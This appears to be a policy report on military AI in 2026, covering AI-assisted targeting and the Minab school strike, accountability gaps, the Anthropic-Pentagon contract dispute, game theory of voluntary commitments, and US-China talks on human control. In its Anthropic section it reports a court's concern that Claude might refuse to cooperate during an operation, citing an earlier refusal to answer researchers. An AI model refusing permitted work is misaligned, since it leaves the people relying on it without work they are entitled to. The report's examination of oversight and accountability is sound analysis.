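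These officers asked for well-founded confidence in AI, and none proposed limiting its use. Helen Toner, who leads a technology research centre at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that the public often underestimates the military's caution, since commanders also want to avoid friendly fire and civilian casualties. She said people still make the crucial decisions, but at a new speed and scale. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran.

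Fewer people now take part in targeting. With Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were not there to look for mistakes, but any of them might have noticed one.

### Measuring whether review works

Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgement. Armed forces could measure this with a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Trainers could mix deliberately wrong targets, such as a school labelled as a military site, into the real proposals. The test would have to be limited to exercises unless engineers could ensure that no planted target would ever reach a weapon.

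The most important result would be the share of planted errors that reviewers refuse. If the true share is near 80 per cent, about 250 planted errors would estimate it to within five percentage points. Planting ten a day would take less than a month. The same records would show how many good targets reviewers refuse, how long they spend on each target, and whether they miss more errors at the end of a shift.

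The trainers could test the argument about tired humans by randomly assigning reviewers to work without AI, to see its recommendation first, or to see it only after making their own assessment. All three groups should work the same hours and receive some files with errors in the underlying database. Outsiders would also need to know what happened to reviewers who refused often, including whether commanders overruled or replaced them.

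Armed forces that keep proper records can already calculate how often their reviewers reject the software's proposals, but that rate is ambiguous on its own. If reviewers approve 999 targets in 1,000, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. Armed forces can find out which only by planting errors on purpose and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

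## Who answers for harm when AI was involved

Planting errors can test how well a group of reviewers catches mistakes, but someone still has to answer for a real mistake. The framework of responsibility that the Political Declaration's sponsors hoped to build would have to specify in advance who must check what, require records good enough for an inquiry, and set consequences for missed checks.

The false report on the Chinese ship shows how hard it is to hold someone responsible without a framework of responsibility. US forces had no common rule for checking a chatbot's claims, so a superior could hardly punish the analyst for missing a check that nobody had assigned. No public account says whether anyone faced consequences.

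### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, for situations in which no person can fairly be held responsible for harm caused by a learning machine. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, but a learning machine gets many of its rules from data and may change them after delivery, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap for some of the harm they cause.

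Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" applied the argument to war and added the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the aircraft might make choices they could not foresee, or a commander whose orders no longer determined what it attacked. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

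One reply is that responsibility stays with whoever deploys the system. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that any gap in responsibility results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". The law requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well, so a commander who launches one that nobody understands is at fault for the launch itself. Filler compares this to the US Navy's practice of removing a captain from command after a negligent collision, even if the captain was asleep when it happened.

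This reply removes much of Sparrow's dilemma. The commander answers for what a predictable weapon does and for the decision to use an unpredictable one. The dilemma remains for a weapon that passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary missiles can also fail this way, but systems that learn may do so more often. The comparison with the captain also has a limit, because a court cannot fairly imprison someone who did nothing wrong personally, even though a navy can fairly take away that person's command to maintain standards.

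Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in 2013 that armed forces already distribute responsibility through the chain of command, so several people can share responsibility for an autonomous weapon. But when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Good records help, and Filler points out that software can log the information behind a decision more fully than a tired officer can remember it. But he distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log may show which officer approved a strike without showing that a superior had left the officer no time to refuse. Filler warns that blame then falls on the lower ranks while senior leaders plead ignorance.

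### The chain from developer to state

International law separates state responsibility from individual criminal liability. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A claimant must prove that the state broke a rule, but does not have to identify a guilty officer. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that the state must then make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Criminal liability requires a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch says that a serious violation is a war crime if a person commits it deliberately or recklessly.

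A state can therefore owe reparation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it. If a mistake happened even though the attackers took every feasible precaution, the state may have broken no rule, and the victims depend on voluntary payments.

| | Duty | Evidence of a breach | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system and tell buyers where it fails | Known failures that the company did not disclose | Contract claims by the government; victims' lawsuits mostly fail |
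| Integrator | Connect the system to the right data and tell users what it does not check | Unconnected databases; training that promised too much | Contract claims, or discipline for military staff |
| Commander | Allow time and staff for checks, and know the system's limits | Orders to skip checks or set alerts aside | Removal from command, court martial, war crimes charges |
| Operator | Carry out the assigned check and report doubts | Logs showing that the operator consulted no other source | Discipline; criminal charges for deliberate or reckless acts |
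| State | Set rules, investigate and repair the harm | Known defects that nobody fixed; no proper inquiry | Claims by the injured state; a court only if both states accept it |

Victims have little chance of winning lawsuits against companies in American courts. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the US government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, because US law protects the government from lawsuits over combat in wartime and the court extended that protection to the suppliers.

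The integrator is the least familiar link in the chain from developer to user. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term for the people who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing software and procedures. They have to understand both developers and users, who may know little about each other. When something goes wrong, people usually blame a design fault or a user error and overlook failures in integration.

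Müller and colleagues write about decisions to start a war. If a program predicts an attack and a government strikes first, it may be impossible to show afterwards that the software was wrong, because nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. An inquiry could judge only how officials reached the decision, including what they checked and which doubts they heard, so records made at the time matter even more than they do for a strike on a building.

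A commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. Prosecutors would instead have to prove that the commander was personally guilty in launching the weapon.

The usual chain also leaves out whoever maintains the data, and in Minab the first mistake was there.

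### Whose failure was Minab?

According to Human Rights Watch, The New York Times reported in March that Central Command officers had created the coordinates for the school from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. On that account, the agency kept a wrong record and the officers failed to check it. Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) adds that officers with outdated information are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images. Gbele objects to the official phrase "human error" because AI may have shaped the earlier steps. She argues that commanders must verify the software's reliability as well as the target, and that having a person present at the end is not enough.

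Palantir's denial of responsibility for Maven's data has some support. The Los Angeles Times reported that two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say. In this case the contract apparently made the government responsible for data quality, while some staff at Central Command thought the software was taking care of it. Preventing such misunderstandings is the integrator's job. Palantir had employees at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, but the public accounts don't show who was supposed to explain its limits.

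In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo makes the harsher argument that failing to set up such a platform properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions, because planners can choose which datasets it uses and have it flag old data. Palantir added its rechecking functions only after the strike, which was not yet known when Bo wrote in March, so it is unclear how much of this Maven could have done in February.

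The harder question is whether anyone committed a crime. Bo acknowledges that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but says gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to argue that the planners neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. That seems too strong if the planners believed the record. If they thought the building was a naval facility, they did not intend to hit a school, and they could have consciously accepted that risk only if they had some reason to doubt the record.

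The case for recklessness is stronger against the senior commanders who ignored the alerts. They knew they were using unverified records, even if they did not know one was for a school. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 knew about this site but did not choose the targets. The UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk, but a court trying one officer would need proof of what that officer knew. An inquiry would have to establish whether the school's record had an alert, who decided to ignore it, and what reason they gave.

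### What has followed

Calls for an inquiry began within two weeks. On 12 March, eight UN experts asked for an independent investigation, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The International Commission of Jurists (2026) called for one into a potential war crime. Human Rights Watch asked Congress to hold a hearing on how US forces choose targets, including the role of AI, and asked the Pentagon to publish its findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

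The UN mission's September report is the only published inquiry by an official body. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* explains that the investigators interviewed 73 people and applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. They cannot bring charges, although prosecutors could use their findings. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, according to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the White House blamed only Iran for war crimes in the conflict, and that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing.

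No route to an international court looks promising. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that could expose Iranian officials to prosecution too, and the same UN mission accused Iran's authorities of crimes against humanity. Many lawyers read the court's statute as requiring more than recklessness for this kind of crime. After the 1988 airliner disaster, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The United States settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. Iran's case relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended.

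That leaves discipline by the US military. After US forces bombed the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. No discipline over Minab has been publicly reported. The Pentagon may have acted privately, but secret discipline gives other commanders little reason to be more careful.

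When a mistake threatens to start a war, the state's responsibility matters more than an officer's guilt. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing would have wanted Washington to promptly admit the mistake, apologize and perhaps pay compensation. A trial of the analyst two years later would have come too late to calm the crisis.

### Turning principles into duties

Voluntary texts already include the principle of human responsibility. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from A Coruña, recommends that states avoid "accountability gaps". Its tenth recommendation assigns legal and ethical responsibility to states and individuals, not machines, and holds them accountable for what they do and fail to do. It does not say which individual must do what.

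The Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework is meant to make principles more specific. Herwin Meerveld, a Dutch air force officer, and Roy Lindelauf, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, describe it in their 2025 policy note *Context is Everything*. They classify military uses of AI by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), type of operation, and phase of conflict. The five types of operation are offensive and defensive operations, each with or without physical force, and service and support. The three phases are peace, the grey zone below open war, and high-intensity warfare. This gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts.

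The same principle leads to different duties in different contexts. Meerveld and Lindelauf use transparency as an example. An underwater vehicle has to classify noisy signals in real time, so its operator needs to see how confident it is. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can audit the calculation before and after they act. In cyberspace, where nobody can approve every action of a defensive program, Meerveld and Lindelauf would move accountability to those who design and oversee it. They propose that officers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists meet to work out the rules for each context and store them in a shared database.

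The framework is good for identifying which questions to ask, but an error can move from one context to another. Software that reads cargo manifests looks like service and support, which would probably have light rules, but its output then became the basis for an armed boarding. Meerveld and Lindelauf allow users to combine contexts, but someone would have to foresee the connection. A safer rule would require anyone who wants to use an AI-generated statement to justify force to verify it first, wherever it came from.

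They also propose mandatory reporting of military AI incidents to a database, with failures graded from minor sensor errors to lethal misfires. Of all their proposals, the database would help an inquiry most, because it could show whether a commander had reason to know about a fault.

MARC was written for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands launched at the first REAIM summit. The commission published its own report in 2025. According to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, the report follows an AI system from design to retirement and gives separate advice to states, armed forces and industry. Michael Horowitz, one of the commissioners, said its recommendations were practical enough for every state to support, but he also wanted a legally binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons. According to heise online's *Artificial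 Intelligence* (2026), parts of the report went into the A Coruña text, which is not binding.

In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) observes that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone uses it. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms, which are meant to cover design, data, testing and support after delivery. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is open to outside contributions, so the text is probably not final.

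None of these proposals gives a particular person a duty with a penalty attached, but defence ministries could. For example, an order could require a named officer to compare every fixed target with an image less than 90 days old. The software would record the image's date and block any target without a recent image. A general could override the block only by signing a written reason, which investigators would receive automatically if civilians died. Under such an order, an officer would have checked a recent image of the school in Minab, or the record would show which general had waived the check.

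### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to limit by contract what its customer does. The US military had used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

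The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude Claude from defence contractors' work as well.

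The government's side has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

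But the contract gave Anthropic little control in practice. The company had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the military used the model. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law the Pentagon relied on did not cover such a case.

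On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a different law, which allows a supplier to be considered a risk without hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Their evidence included Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers at one agency. According to the California court, that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The appeals court also thought that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW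 Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, but the court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon cannot use Claude and its contractors cannot use it in their work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies can.

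The dispute shows that a company's limits are a weak safeguard. Anthropic had no records that would have revealed a breach, and when it insisted on its terms, the customer could punish it and turn to competitors. "All lawful uses" is also hard to reconcile with the Political Declaration's measure on well-defined uses.

Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon by email that the company did not consider Claude safe for lethal autonomous warfare. If a commander used it that way anyway and civilians died, investigators could use the email as evidence that the department knew about the risk.

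## Whether voluntary commitments change what states do

The Pentagon dropped its supplier's contract terms once they became inconvenient, and a state can drop its own promises to other states even more easily. At A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so voluntary commitments would do almost nothing to restrain them. Only some of the risks of military AI fit that description.

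### When restraint pays

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint, such as testing a system fully before deploying it, and racing, such as deploying it immediately. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, on an arbitrary scale. Its rival faces the same choice with the same values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 1 |
| State races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

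The result depends on what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose this is worth 3. If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. A state that puts the chance at 40 per cent will race, because it expects 2.4 from racing and 2.2 from restraint. If its estimate rises to 60 per cent, it will hold back, because it then expects 2.6 from racing and 2.8 from restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because each doubts the other, so reliable information can change what they do.

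If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* on average, 1 more than restraint for every value of *p*. Even a state certain that its rival will keep its promise does better by breaking its own. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival does not help. Restraint can be the better choice only when racing against a restrained rival is worth less than 4, the value of mutual restraint. Just below 4, a state must be very sure of its rival to choose restraint. At 3.5, for example, it must think the rival at least two-thirds likely to show restraint.

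Even in the easier case, a bare promise is weak evidence that a state will hold back. A state that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it also has reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A careful rival will therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as observers at an exercise or a system that visibly stays out of service.

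Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state may do better by showing restraint if being caught breaking a promise would damage its reputation. If that damage is worth 3 and the chance of discovery is *d*, racing carries an extra expected loss of 3*d*, which outweighs the gain of 1 only if *d* is above one third. This deterrent depends on the state having made a promise. But the chance that others would discover a skipped software test is probably close to zero.

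Voluntary commitments can also hold through repetition. Suppose two states show restraint each year, but each will start racing permanently once it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 every year after that. If the rival finds out after one year, cheating brings no net gain as long as the state values next year at least a third as much as this one. If discovery takes five years, the state must value each year at least 80 per cent as much as the year before, and if it takes ten, 90 per cent. A government that fears losing a war within months does not give the future that much weight.

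### Which risks fit which case

Nobody can measure these payoffs, and they change when a war begins. The table gives a rough judgement for five risks.

| Risk | Gain from racing while the rival holds back | What a voluntary measure can do |
|---|---|---|
| False intelligence or outdated target records | Small, because the errors also hurt the state that makes them | Prompt a state to give orders that already suit it |
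| A rival mistakes an accident or exercise for an attack | Below 4 in most crises | Provide information through hotlines and advance notice |
| AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Below 4 if a state's weapons can survive a first strike | Reassure the rival, especially if experts compare their safeguards |
| Faster targeting with fewer checks | Probably above 4 in wartime | Little, because outsiders cannot see the checks |
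| Drones that finish an attack after jamming | Above 4 in wartime | Little without a way to detect breaches |

The first row is not really a dilemma, because a state gains from checking a manifest whatever its rival does.

A country with nuclear missile submarines at sea can strike back after any attack, so it gains little by letting a machine decide within minutes. A country that fears losing its leaders and its missiles in a first strike may see more to gain. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead, although it left the last decision to officers in a bunker.

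Faster targeting is the hard case. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon wants the same. Leaders also act on the payoffs they believe they face. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) If he means this literally, he thinks racing against a restrained rival is worth far more than 5.

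### Hotlines and rules at sea

Confidence-building measures have a longer record than promises about AI. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, a teleprinter link, because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had sometimes taken half a day to arrive and decode. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. A similar message could prevent a miscalculation after an AI error.

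Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline was also available in October 1973, when the United States put its forces on worldwide alert during the next Arab-Israeli war. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but leaders can also use it to make threats, and it does not resolve a real conflict of interest.

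Its successors have covered new subjects. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the two countries agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. It is hard to say whether the warning changed anything, since nobody knows what Russia would have done without it.

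The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has a better record. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and sometimes collided with each other, and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other, may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. The two navies meet every year to review complaints. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in *International Security*, and the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

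Part of the improvement probably came from better relations between the two countries, since Richard Nixon was in Moscow that same week to sign the first nuclear arms agreements. The rules did not stop every clash. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union considered its own. But the rules had advantages that rules for military AI would lack. Any crew could see and photograph a breach, a collision endangered both ships, and captains gave up almost nothing by keeping clear.

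The agreement is legally binding, which complicates the argument about voluntary commitments. The US government signed it as an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote but creates duties under international law as a treaty does. Supporters of soft law therefore cannot cite it as a success for non-binding commitments. It also gives only limited support to the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because it limited no weapons and has no inspectors, court or penalties. It worked because both navies wanted the rules and each could see whether the other followed them.

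The best example of unwritten restraint is from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, though American officials have since complained that Russia did not finish its part. Bush had good reasons to act whatever Moscow did, because he no longer needed most of the weapons and feared that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its nuclear weapons.

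### The Vienna Document

Russia's treatment of the Vienna Document shows how voluntary measures fare when one side prepares for war. The document, last updated in 2011, is a set of political commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Members agree to exchange data on their forces every year, accept a few inspections, give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers to those involving at least 13,000.

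Russia found ways around the Vienna Document's limits years before it abandoned them. In 2017 it announced 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise with Belarus, just under the number that would have required observers, while several NATO governments expected many times more. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand an explanation for the Russian forces on its border. Russia did not give one, and it invaded within two weeks. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces, according to War on the Rocks.

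Legal force might not have helped, since in 2007 Russia had suspended its part in the binding treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. War on the Rocks suggests that even a broken measure has some value, because a state that departs from the agreed behaviour gives its rivals a warning. Moscow's silence added little warning in 2022 because American satellites had already shown the build-up. A similar silence about AI would add more, because rivals can see much less from outside.

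### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had hotlines and rules for years, but these have worked poorly when most needed. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had put the wrong building on the target list and relied on databases that did not show the embassy's actual location. The two governments had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before, but a week passed before President Jiang Zemin spoke to Bill Clinton. Washington sent an envoy to Beijing to explain the mistake in detail and later paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building. China publicly rejected the explanation.

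In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and in 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Both times American officials had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts by phone, and in 2023 China's defence minister declined the call.

In 2014 the American and Chinese militaries agreed on non-binding rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the preceding decade. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen channels in November 2023, and the Pentagon recorded fewer dangerous intercepts in its next reports.

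The rules were in force the whole time, so they cannot explain the rise or the fall. The reopened channels may have helped, but Beijing's decision to improve relations could have led to both the talks and the safer flying. The figures also come from the Pentagon, and China blames American surveillance flights near its coast.

China and the United States were using their military channels again in late 2026. Crisis-communication officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the 2014 rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

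### What the Declaration's endorsers have done

The governments that endorsed the Political Declaration formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight in 2024. The UN Web TV description of a later side event lists exchanges between experts, shared practices and help for states with less experience, but names no state that changed an order, delayed a system or rejected one because of the Declaration.

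Some endorsing states have adopted national rules that resemble the Declaration's measures. In November 2024 the British defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI, which requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer for responsible AI. In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research on AI-equipped weapons, under which planned high-risk systems go through legal and technical review. But Britain had published the principles behind its directive in 2022, before the Declaration existed. The Declaration may have influenced Japan's later guidelines, though a ministry starting to buy AI weapons would have needed rules of this kind anyway.

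George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *International Organization* in 1996 that states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would do anyway, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that an agreement works. To estimate the Declaration's effect, researchers would have to compare states that endorsed it with similar states that did not, before and after November 2023. Suppose the share with a rule that each AI system must have a defined use rose from 30 to 60 per cent among endorsing states and from 10 to 30 per cent among the others. The endorsing states gained 30 points and the others 20, so the Declaration could account for at most about 10 points. Even that difference might exist because governments that endorse such texts are more likely to adopt the rule anyway.

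Written rules are the easiest evidence to count, but a decision that required a government to give something up would be better evidence. For example, a ministry might withhold a system from service because it failed a test introduced after the ministry endorsed the Declaration. Ministries could publish the number of systems they reject without identifying them, but none seems to do so.

When American policy changed, the Declaration did not stop Hegseth's January 2026 memo from putting speed ahead of safeguards, and it has no body that could find a state in breach. The safeguards that survived did so because they were based on statute or, like Directive 3000.09, on an order to the Pentagon's own staff. Voluntary commitments seem to last only as long as the policy that produced them.

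Other governments continued to some extent without Washington by endorsing the A Coruña text. Some states that value these standards for their own sake will keep them after Washington loses interest, and this has some value. But the Declaration was meant to reassure rivals as well as allies, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it.

### The American and Chinese understandings

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting and added that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement has no legal force, and neither side explained how the other could check compliance. It is still the clearest understanding between them, because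 it names one decision and both sides described it in nearly the same words.

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

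Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September, *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American text had the same two elements but used the term "SI" throughout. The Chinese account also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks. On the same day, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

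The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies tell it about serious incidents. The two sides would then need to settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

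The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents mainly covers civilian accidents, and the officials in charge come from economic ministries. On 10 November Bessent told an American audience that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A military accident would more naturally go through the defence ministries' channels. If a drone fired on a ship because its software had misread a radar signal, it would be unclear which line an officer should use.

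The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Later in the interview he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second would allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had launched the operation.

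The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which quotes Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech comparison of the two accounts, raises the unanswered question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack.

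| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on SI and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, with AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human takes part in launching any major military operation | AI always remains under human control |

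Bessent may have described a real understanding that the Chinese side preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. At the same summit, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". By the end of November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent's narrow version is compatible with Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which may be why Washington could accept it so easily.

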